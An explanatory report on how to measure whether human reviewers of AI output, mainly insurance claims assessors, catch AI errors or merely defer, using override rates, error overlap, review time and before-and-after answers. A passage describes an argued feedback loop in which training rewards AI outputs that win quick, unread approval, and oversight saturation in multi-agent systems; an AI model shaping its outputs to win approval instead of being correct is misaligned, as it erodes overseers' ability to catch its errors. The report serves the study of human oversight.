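# Measuring the competence of human reviewers who work with AI

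## What human reviewers of AI output do and how their judgement can fail

A human reviewer of AI output accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces, or decides a case with the system's answer in view. An insurance assessor who settles claims with an AI recommendation on the screen is one example. Radiologists, content moderators and programmers who check machine-written code do similar work. Their employers give them the final say because AI systems make mistakes that somebody has to catch. It is hard to tell from outside whether a particular reviewer would catch them, because as long as the AI is right, a competent assessor who studies every file and one who approves every file without reading it leave much the same record.

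Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes a working system of this kind. Since July 2025, the insurer has used it in Australia for claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy, work on each claim. One plans the workflow, another handles data security, and others check the policy's cover, the weather on the day and signs of fraud, and calculate a payout. An audit agent then summarises the agents' decisions for a claims professional, who reads the summary and decides on the payment. The claim reaches the professional less than five minutes after the customer submits it.

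Suppose the assessor works this way on household claims of every size. For each claim, she sees a summary of the file, a recommendation to pay or refuse, and an amount. She confirms or changes the recommendation and the amount.

### Competence and independence

Competence is the ability to reach right answers on the cases under review, with or without the AI. Independence is the degree to which the reviewer's answers, and especially her errors, do not follow the AI's. An insurance assessor who never looks at the AI's recommendation but regularly misreads the flood exclusion is independent but gets those claims wrong. If the AI is right on 95 claims in 100, an assessor who confirms every recommendation is also right on 95 but has contributed nothing.

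Insurance claims assessors can be highly competent unaided. Four claims experts worked through a sample of about a tenth of *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated insurance cases, without seeing the reference answers. They matched the reference payout decision 96.8% of the time, but the two experts in each pair agreed with each other on only about 91% of judgements. So a competent assessor will sometimes disagree with a competent AI, and the disagreement alone isn't evidence that either is incompetent.

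An insurer wants competence because claimants should get the right money. It wants independence because a second check that fails wherever the first one fails is not worth its salary. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives this a mathematical form. The subject there is AI that writes and tests software, but the formula carries over to claims. Let b be the probability that the AI gets a given claim wrong, and t the probability that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. Both vary from claim to claim. If the two fail independently on any single claim, the share of all claims on which an error gets through is

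mean(b) × mean(t) + cov(b, t)

where cov, the covariance, is positive when the claims that trip up the AI also tend to be the ones on which the reviewer misses errors.

Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard. The AI errs on 2% of the easy claims and 18% of the hard ones, and the assessor would miss 5% of errors on easy claims and 35% on hard ones. Averaged across the two groups, the AI's error rate is 10% and her miss rate is 20%, and multiplying these averages suggests that 2% of claims go out wrong. The true figure is 3.2% (half of 0.02 × 0.05 plus half of 0.18 × 0.35), because the AI makes most of its errors on hard claims, where she misses more of them. She therefore catches 68% of the AI's errors, rather than the 80% implied by her average miss rate.

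In that example, the reviewer's errors are linked to the AI's because hard claims are hard for both, even though neither has deferred to the other. Reading the AI's verdict before forming a view also ties the reviewer's errors to the AI's. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a checker-system pair, because the same checker can be independent of one system but not another.

The two goals can conflict. If the AI is right far more often than the staff, an insurer that considers only this month's payouts loses money when an assessor overrides the AI. But the insurer still needs people who would notice if a change in policy wording or a new kind of fraud had made the AI's answers unreliable. A claimant who contests a refusal can also reasonably expect that a person looked at the file.

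### What research on automation established before AI assistants

Concern about people who supervise machines is much older than AI recommendations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and aircraft, where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. She argued that this arrangement erodes the skills operators need to take over, because skills fade without use. Their manual control becomes less well timed, and they find it harder to recall how the plant behaves the less often they use that knowledge. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to step in, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than average.

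Watching is no easier than taking over. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Bainbridge noted that making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, a human has no clear basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, and called this "an impossible task".

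Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to the claims office. The assessor has to act on every claim, so the half-hour limit on watching a dial that rarely changes does not obviously apply. The logical difficulty is also less severe, because an AI that outperforms her on average may still make errors she can see, such as overlooking a second invoice in the file. Bainbridge's point about generations applies best. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems relied on skills their successors could not be expected to have. The same concern applies when an assessor who has settled claims from the file alone for ten years is succeeded by a colleague who joined last year.

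In her article, *deskilling* means what happens to a job when it shrinks to monitoring. The word now more commonly means a person's loss of unaided ability as a result of working with automation.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Researchers came to study these problems in two fields, as complacency (checking a system less because it usually works) and automation bias (the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or miss what the system did not flag). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both and offered a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, so an assessor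 who also has a queue of phone calls to answer is more likely to become complacent than one who is not busy.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on bad advice, as when an assessor refuses a valid claim because the AI recommended refusal. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because nothing prompted her to. Allianz says another of its tools, Insurance Copilot, flags critical factors that adjusters might otherwise miss, but adjusters may still miss whatever the tool doesn't flag. Both errors are also a risk for court staff who review *default judgments*, which are rulings against defendants who never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that flags legal requirements for people checking these cases. Staff typically have about four minutes for each case. A false flag can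 lead a reviewer to reject a sound filing, and with so little time she can easily take the absence of a flag to mean that the filing has no problems.

Deference is broader than automation bias. It means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, when the reviewer's own assessment does not support that answer. Most answers adopted this way will be correct, so deference usually does no visible harm, which makes it difficult to detect.

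The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The finding about effort matters for anyone who designs a screen for reviewing insurance claims. If "approve" takes one click and "change" takes a written justification, the insurer has made it easier to defer to the AI than to correct it, whatever its training course recommends.

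Bengio and colleagues have less evidence on deskilling. They rely mainly on one clinical study, in which clinicians' unaided detection of tumours fell by about six percentage points after some months of AI support, and they call for further studies. They regard the idea that such losses might add up across institutions as "highly speculative".

### How the AI shapes what the reviewer judges

The experiments above mostly gave a person a case and a piece of advice. In a real claims department, the AI has usually been working on the case for some time before the assessor opens it.

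The AI system selects which cases people review. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) reports that in German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, and cases go to human experts when the system is uncertain. In the Australian food-spoilage scheme, potential rejections go to experienced handlers. This is a sensible use of expensive staff, but a claim may never reach a person if the system is confident and wrong. Reviewers also see mostly doubtful claims, with few ordinary ones to compare them with. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

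The AI also frames the evidence and the options. An assessor who reads a summary cannot notice what it leaves out unless she opens the file. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) quotes a claims worker who says a previous employer's AI often put claims in the wrong category and produced faulty summaries, which adjusters then had to deal with. A consultant adds that an AI summary missing one important detail from a medical report can result in an inaccurate payout. These are anecdotes from unhappy workers, but they show that adjusters catch some errors, though a claim in the wrong department is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Recruitment has the same problem. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, warns that an interface can anchor reviewers on a score, make unsupported reasons seem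 authoritative, and shift people's effort from assessing the evidence to confirming the answer. The options on the screen matter too, since an assessor offered only "pay" and "refuse" may not think of partial payment.

Finally, the AI can influence what later counts as the right answer. This may happen when an insurer checks its system against the outcomes of claims that assessors settled after seeing the system's recommendation.

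### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

An assessor who gets one recommendation per claim has a much smaller job than a reviewer supervising agents that carry out long chains of steps and stop to ask for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising such agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Theirs is a position paper that supports its argument with other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

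Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody needs to watch agents while they run, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and checking only the finished output misses some errors. But the person watching is usually also the user, who wants the job done and has to keep answering requests for approval. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and calls to other software faster than anyone can read them. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue, and fall back on shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program).

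Delegating work to AI agents also erodes people's skills, as Bainbridge argued automation does to control-room operators. Each task a person hands to an agent is one less chance to practise looking for evidence or considering other explanations. People who had these skills lose them, and newcomers may never acquire them.

The newest part of the argument is that careless approvals can create a feedback loop, even if no developer intends it. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval. Suppose a tired overseer approves a plan without reading it and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans simple enough to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful.

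*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes much the same decline, which it calls "oversight saturation". Activity compounds with the number of agents, and reviewers first trust too much, then tire, and finally disengage. This process can continue for a long time before any particular failure reveals it.

The evidence is stronger for some steps in this chain than for others. Developers and researchers have described approval fatigue and the shortcuts directly. There is less evidence for lost skill, and much of it comes from work other than supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and give no measured instance of it. The mechanism is plausible, and it would be surprising if approvals always reflected careful scrutiny, but it is unknown how much this has changed any deployed system.

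One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This reply is weaker for the assessor with a single recommendation and a short file, who is closer to the position of someone reading search results. But the claims professional at Allianz reads one agent's account of what a team of agents did, so even a 250-dollar claim for spoiled food can involve the harder task of supervising agents.

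Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that a reader needs judgement to use an explanation, that explanations can increase trust without justifying it, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. They also respond to the suggestion that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They say this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that AI trained on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people who supplied them.

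Based on this diagnosis, they recommend that reviewers record a view before seeing the AI's, regularly do some of the work without it, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. They also want employers to drop targets that reward volume and to stop people from giving approvals they gain from. They concede that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, which suggests that an employer who chooses a system by staff satisfaction will choose the wrong design.

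An employer could test their thesis. If it is right, the same assessor should catch fewer of the AI's errors after a year of reviewing than she did at the start, on claims of equal difficulty and when she is not tired.

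## What accuracy, override rates and speed reveal and hide

An insurer can't tell whether an assessor catches fewer errors than she did a year ago unless it knows which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and nobody has checked most of them. It can more easily sample her decisions and count how many were right, and its software can log how often she changes a recommendation and how long she keeps each claim open. But any of these figures can look good while she catches almost none of the AI's errors.

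### Three assessors with the same AI

Take claims with two possible answers, pay or refuse, and suppose the insurer has a reliable answer key for a sample of them. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let f be the assessor's false-alarm rate, the share of the AI's correct recommendations that she wrongly changes, and c her correction rate, the share of its wrong recommendations that she puts right. She can end up with the right answer by leaving a correct recommendation alone, which happens on p(1 − f) of all claims, or by changing a wrong one, which happens on (1 − p)c of them. So

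accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Her override rate, the share of all recommendations she changes, adds up her mistaken changes and her good ones:

override rate = pf + (1 − p)c

Suppose the AI is right on 95% of claims. One assessor accepts every recommendation. An independent assessor decides each claim from the file herself and is right 90% of the time, whatever the AI recommends. A selective assessor changes a recommendation only when she finds definite evidence against it.

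| Assessor | Correction rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Independent | 90% | 10% | 90.0% | 14.0% |
| Selective | 60% | 2% | 96.1% | 4.9% |

The assessor who never opens a file scores higher on accuracy than the independent assessor, who reads them all. In 1,000 claims, the independent assessor corrects 45 of the AI's 50 errors but spoils 95 of its 950 correct answers, which leaves her at 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for the AI alone. Because an AI that is right 95% of the time gives 19 correct answers for every error, an assessor improves on it only if the share of errors she corrects is more than 19 times the share of correct answers she spoils.

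The selective assessor does improve on the AI's accuracy, but the insurer would have trouble detecting the improvement. In 1,000 claims, she corrects about 30 of the AI's errors and changes about 19 of its correct answers to wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The override rate can at least identify the assessor who accepts everything. Ghanem proposes comparing it with the AI's measured error rate, arguing that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing its work. This works if there are enough claims, but over only 20, the selective assessor would also make no changes 37% of the time.

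An override rate above zero is much less useful. An assessor who reversed 4.9% of claims at random would have the same override rate as the selective assessor, but an accuracy of 90.6%. In a more extreme example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right on two thirds of cases and people follow it on two thirds. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they reject. A high override rate is no better a sign than a moderate one, and assessors given a target of 5% would probably meet it whether or not they reversed the right claims. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight, and calls for people to review individual cases alongside the figures.

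Together, the AI's accuracy, the assessor's accuracy and her override rate on the same yes-or-no claims let the insurer work out what share of the AI's errors she corrects and what share of its correct answers she spoils. The selective assessor changes 4.9% of recommendations and is 1.1 points more accurate than the AI. Half the sum of those numbers, 3.0%, is the share of all claims she corrects, and half the difference, 1.9%, is the share she spoils. The AI is wrong on 5% of claims and right on 95%, so she corrects 60% of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers. The method fails for payout amounts, because an assessor can replace one wrong amount with another.

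Even these two rates do not show whether the selective assessor deferred to the AI. She might have caught 90% of the errors from the file alone, then dropped a third of her objections when she saw that the AI disagreed, or 60% might be the best she can do on such claims. The table would look the same in either case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that a person's agreement with the AI does not reveal how its advice influenced them.

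### Measuring whether errors coincide

A high rate of agreement between assessor and AI does not by itself show dependence, because two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions (0.95² + 0.05²). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, concludes that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. It is better evidence of dependence if the two are wrong on the same cases more often than their error rates alone would predict.

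Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure this with the excess joint error:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(reviewer wrong) × P(AI wrong)

The measure is zero if the errors fall independently, positive if they coincide more often than by chance, and negative if they coincide less often. On yes-or-no claims it equals p(1 − p)(1 − f − c). For the assessor who accepts everything it is 4.75 percentage points, the highest value possible with this AI if changes are at least as common on wrong recommendations as on right ones. For the independent assessor it is zero. It is 1.8 points for the selective assessor and 4.3 for the one who reverses claims at random, so it separates two assessors whom the override rate could not.

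Its size depends on how many errors the AI makes, so it is awkward for comparing systems. *Error consistency* adjusts for this. It takes the rate at which two judges are right together or wrong together, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. The three assessors score 1, 0 and 0.42. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks, explains that when both judges are usually right, their few errors are the informative cases.

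That is also its weakness, since good reviewers of good systems make few errors to analyse. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure is undefined if both judges are perfect and zero if exactly one of them is. Its possible range also narrows as the difference between the judges' accuracies grows, so an insurer should be careful about using it to rank a novice against a veteran.

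Reviewers can make the same errors as the AI without deferring to it, as the earlier example of easy and hard claims showed. Separating the effect of hard cases from the AI's influence requires measuring how much the AI's errors overlap with those of people who have not seen its answers.

### What assistance did to 416 raters

Shi and colleagues have that baseline. They recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe. Others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, and others tested cultural knowledge. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models often get wrong, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on only 65.3% of them.

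Three raters answered each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the committee's. Some raters worked unaided. Some saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. For the remaining raters, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the others blank.

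The committees were right on 62.5% of items unaided, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. On accuracy alone, the assistance appeared to make little difference.

The models' help greatly changed which items the committees got right. Where Sonnet was wrong, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% unaided and 20.6% with its candidate answers. Where Gemini was wrong, accuracy was 36.2% unaided and 21.8% with its subtasks. Where the model was right, accuracy was higher with help, by 7.3 points for Sonnet and 11.5 for Gemini. These gains roughly cancelled the losses.

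The excess joint error can be calculated from the published figures. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and unaided committees were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong, so both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 13.0%, the product of their error rates (37.5% × 34.7%). The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Committee | Model compared | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Excess (points) |
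|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 22.0% | 13.0% | 9.0 |
| With candidate answers | Sonnet | 27.6% | 13.3% | 14.3 |
| Unaided | Gemini | 23.4% | 13.7% | 9.7 |
| With subtasks | Gemini | 28.6% | 13.0% | 15.6 |

More than half of the overlap was there before anyone saw any advice. Hard items account for some of it. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because two judges who are both right will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. The additional five or six points are associated with assistance. Unaided committees could have corrected Sonnet on about 500 items, compared with about 280 for committees that had its candidate answers.

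Even so, unaided human committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. The more accurate judge is therefore not always better at catching another judge's mistakes.

Giving raters alternatives did little to protect them from Sonnet's errors. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of its other candidates was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on items about which of two replies a user preferred, even though they couldn't see Sonnet's ranking. In one case, a trading agent had reported an insider tip to its manager, and all three unaided raters correctly judged the report honest. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, but with less confidence than the unaided raters. The researchers write that these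 raters doubted the answer and deferred anyway.

Shi and colleagues describe all these comparisons as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and cannot show from their records that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. They also tested each form of assistance with only one model, and they scored raters against the models' standalone answers, which were not always the advice on the screen. On two datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. This may help explain why accuracy on one of those datasets, a set of factual questions, was 26.3 points lower with the candidate answers. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is therefore at best a rough estimate of the effect of seeing advice, but the pattern appeared with both models and both methods, and deference would produce such a pattern.

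Shi and colleagues also found two errors in their own data that an insurer could easily repeat. Older responses were mistakenly included in the unaided condition, so on one dataset about seven people answered each question instead of three. This made assistance look worse than it was, because larger committees vote more accurately. On another dataset, the program that read the answers discarded 25.8% of unaided responses because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of those given with subtasks. This accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset. The researchers corrected both errors before publishing, but a claims department that compares two teams from its logs may not check for them.

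Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of error people make. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, committees gave the right answer 89.7% of the time unaided, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans was higher with assistance, but if the reviewer's job is to stop dangerous plans, that gain doesn't make up for missing more of them.

Other ways of presenting advice may avoid the problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain et al., 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which raters saw the evidence an AI had gathered but not its verdict. On items the AI judged correctly, their accuracy was 79.3%, against 71.3% for raters without the AI's help. On items it got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, a difference too small to count as an effect. The model had low confidence on all these items, so it is less clear what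 would happen with an AI that was confident but wrong. Without separate figures for the AI's right and wrong answers, nobody could have distinguished this design from one that merely made people agree with the AI.

### When a reviewer's own changes make the work worse

None of this makes independence valuable in itself. The independent assessor is right on 90% of claims whatever the AI does, so her effect on the final decisions depends entirely on how good the AI is. If the correction and false-alarm rates stay the same, the three assessors score as follows:

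| Assessor | AI right on 80% | AI right on 95% | AI right on 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Independent | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Selective | 90.4% | 96.1% | 97.6% |

The independent assessor improves decisions when the AI is poor but makes them worse when it is excellent. Even the selective assessor makes decisions worse once the AI is right on more than about 96.8% of claims, unless she becomes more reluctant to change its answers. The table also shows a reason to keep her, which is that she limits the damage if the AI gets worse. If new policy wording cut the AI's accuracy from 99% to 80% overnight, the accuracy of her decisions would fall by about 7 points, compared with 19 for the colleague who accepts everything.

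Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found a pattern much like the flat middle row. In a randomised trial run from Yale, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced people from the same fields graded the work out of 7. Merali also had models do the analytical and writing tasks by themselves, and the graders marked that work in the same way.

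On those tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52, and people with a model averaged 4.34. The models' own work improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged more than 6. But the grades of people using a model stayed at about 4.35, whether they had an early model or one of the strongest. People improved on the answers of weak models, which earned between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, but handed in worse work than strong models produced alone, which earned between 5 and 6.

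Merali interprets this as people actively degrading good answers. That is possible, but some participants may instead never have got the model to produce an answer as good as the one it gave when working alone. They were doing a task with a chatbot, whereas an assessor has a finished recommendation in front of her. Laziness is not an obvious explanation either, because a grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay for the task, and submitting the best models' answers unchanged would usually have earned that grade.

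Whatever the mechanism, the final work depended a good deal on the person, and with the best models this made it worse. An employer who took heavy editing as a sign of careful review would have rewarded the wrong people. The trial doesn't show that specialists would do the same in their own field. Its participants were mostly recruited online and had about half an hour for each task.

### Why a fast review is hard to interpret

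In the same trial, each year of progress in the models cut the time people took per task by about 8%. An insurer would see a similar fall whether its AI got better or its assessors stopped checking.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, explains why the two are so easily confused. The model there treats checking as a search. If a recommendation contains an error, the assessor needs s minutes on average to find it, and the chance that she has found it after V minutes is

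1 − e^(−V/s)

which rises quickly at first and then flattens. Let q be the AI's error rate, R the minutes it takes to repair an error she finds, and D the minutes it costs somebody later if she misses it. An assessor who wants to keep the total as low as possible should check only if q is above a threshold,

q* = s / (D − R)

and above that threshold she should check for

V = s × ln(q / q*)

minutes. Lijo's illustration has an error that takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets out. The threshold is then 0.85%. If the AI errs on 5% of claims, the assessor should spend 8.9 minutes checking each one, and 0.85% of claims will still go out wrong.

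That last figure doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, as long as the rate is above the threshold. A better AI lets a sensible assessor work faster, but it doesn't make her decisions more accurate until it is good enough to leave unchecked. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and she knows it, her checking time falls to about 50 seconds, and 0.85% of claims still go out wrong. If the error rate is still 5% but she believes it has fallen to 1%, she also checks for about 50 seconds, but 4.2% of claims go out wrong. She saves a little over 8 minutes per claim but creates about 20 minutes of work for somebody else. The insurer's record of checking times would be identical in both cases, so the insurer could distinguish them only by auditing the finished claims.

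The exact numbers depend on the simplifying assumptions that each claim has at most one error that matters, that the assessor decides in advance how long to look, and that she never raises a false alarm. But Lijo also proves a weaker result that holds for any search curve. An assessor who overrates the AI never checks for longer than one who judges it correctly, and never lets fewer errors through.

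Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up one at a time. The prompt stated the cost of each lookup and of a missed error. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came entirely from checking fewer figures. People may behave differently, and a model that follows the costs in its prompt is weak evidence about a tired assessor.

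Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that the experimenters had chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, in 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, only 60.0% did, in 26.2 minutes. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in wrong answers gives 47 minutes, so the AI was worth using on this problem only if somebody could correct a wrong answer in less time than that. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment, and Lijo notes that it is not possible to tell which from the published data.

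Fast reviews can be careless, but requiring a minimum time may not make reviewers more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that, across the datasets, large increases in time did not consistently go with gains in accuracy. On one item, which asked raters to choose the better of two replies, three unaided raters took between 27 and 80 seconds and all chose correctly. Three raters with Gemini's subtasks took between 57 and 347 seconds and all chose the wrong reply. Gemini had already filled in a chain of answers that pointed to the wrong reply, and the raters spent their extra time working through that chain.

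Review time is better evidence of a careless review than of a careful one. An assessor who approves a 55-page file in eight seconds has not read it, but if she takes eight minutes, the insurer knows only that the file was open for that long. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

### An assistant that made people faster and more accurate

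Speed and accuracy improved together in the court study *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, where the files average about 55 pages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the case met each of seven legal requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence about the effect of assistance than the comparison by Shi and colleagues.

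The assistant cites the passage or table behind each recommendation and links to the page. Accuracy improved most on requirements where students had previously searched many pages for one fact, such as the date of the defendant's last payment. Once the assistant had found the date, students could check it quickly. Lijo's model predicts this combination of faster checking and higher accuracy. If citations halve the time it takes to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time at a 5% error rate falls from 8.9 minutes to 6.2, and the share of errors that reviewers miss also halves.

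The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on several requirements they followed some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Their ability to find defective cases is less certain because there were few to find. On the requirement about the chain of ownership of the debt, only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect, and each group found three of them.

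Averaged over the seven requirements, the published accuracies are about 88.4% for unaided students, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students who used it. A student who accepted every recommendation would have achieved about four fifths of the gain in accuracy, in almost no time. The students who used the assistant corrected more than half of its errors, which by the accuracy formula would alone have put them at least 3.6 points ahead of it. They finished only about one point ahead, so they must also have changed correct recommendations in at least 2.6% of their decisions. These figures are derived from rounded averages, and the students' lead over the assistant was not statistically significant.

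The students were therefore checking, but the headline figures would have looked nearly as good if they had not been. They were also new to the work and used the assistant for only one session. The researchers plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, where staff would have time to get used to an assistant that is usually right.

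## Comparing a reviewer's answer before and after AI advice

The law students who used the court assistant agreed with it on most requirements, and many of them would have given the same answers without it, so their final answers don't show which ones they took from the assistant. An employer can find out how much a particular reviewer takes from the AI by asking for her answer before and after she sees the AI's.

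Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. In a claims office, the assessor is the judge and the AI is the advisor. She reads the file and records "pay" or "refuse". The screen then shows the AI's recommendation, and she records a final answer, which may be the same as her first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found that 20 used this procedure.

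### Why agreement says nothing about reliance

When a reviewer's first answer matches the AI's recommendation, she will normally give the same final answer whether she trusts the AI completely or ignores it. Only cases where her first answer and the recommendation differ are informative about her reliance on the AI. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) leaves out cases where they match when measuring reliance.

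Final answers alone can be very misleading about how much reviewers relied on an AI. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and answered again. In one study, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. The final answers agreed with the AI's at almost the same rate in both studies, 71% for the MRI scans and 72% for the X-rays. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the advice, while the orthopaedists changed 24%.

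Most of the radiologists' agreement with the AI existed before they saw its advice. They were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so on yes-or-no questions they would have agreed on about 67% of scans even if their errors were unrelated. They were also reluctant to change their answers, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer several times as often as they switched to the AI's.

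### Measures for the cases of disagreement

Final answers alone could not settle whether the selective assessor, who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers, had deferred to it. Suppose that from the file alone she is right on 90% of claims, whether or not the AI is, and that she changes some answers once she sees the recommendation. Her record for 1,000 claims might look like this:

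| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 76 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 5 |

She and the AI disagreed on 140 claims. The *switch fraction* is the share of these on which she moved to the AI's answer:

switch fraction = (15 + 76) / 140 = 65%

It treats a good switch and a bad one alike. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that separate them. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switches to right advice after a wrong first answer, and *relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps a right first answer against wrong advice:

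relative AI reliance = 76 / (76 + 19) = 80%

relative self-reliance = 30 / (30 + 15) = 67%

Ideally both would be 100%. This assessor gave up 15 correct objections because of the AI, but it also rescued her from 76 mistakes.

A colleague who never changes her mind could have the same final answers if her first answers were already that good. Her relative AI reliance would be 0% and her relative self-reliance 100%. Both assessors finish at 96.1% accuracy, but if the AI broke down, the first assessor would fall to 90% while her colleague would stay at 96.1%.

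For payout amounts, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the assessor first writes 400 dollars, the AI recommends 600 and she settles on 550, the weight is 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The weight is undefined if she and the AI started with the same amount. On yes-or-no claims where they disagree, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the switch fraction.

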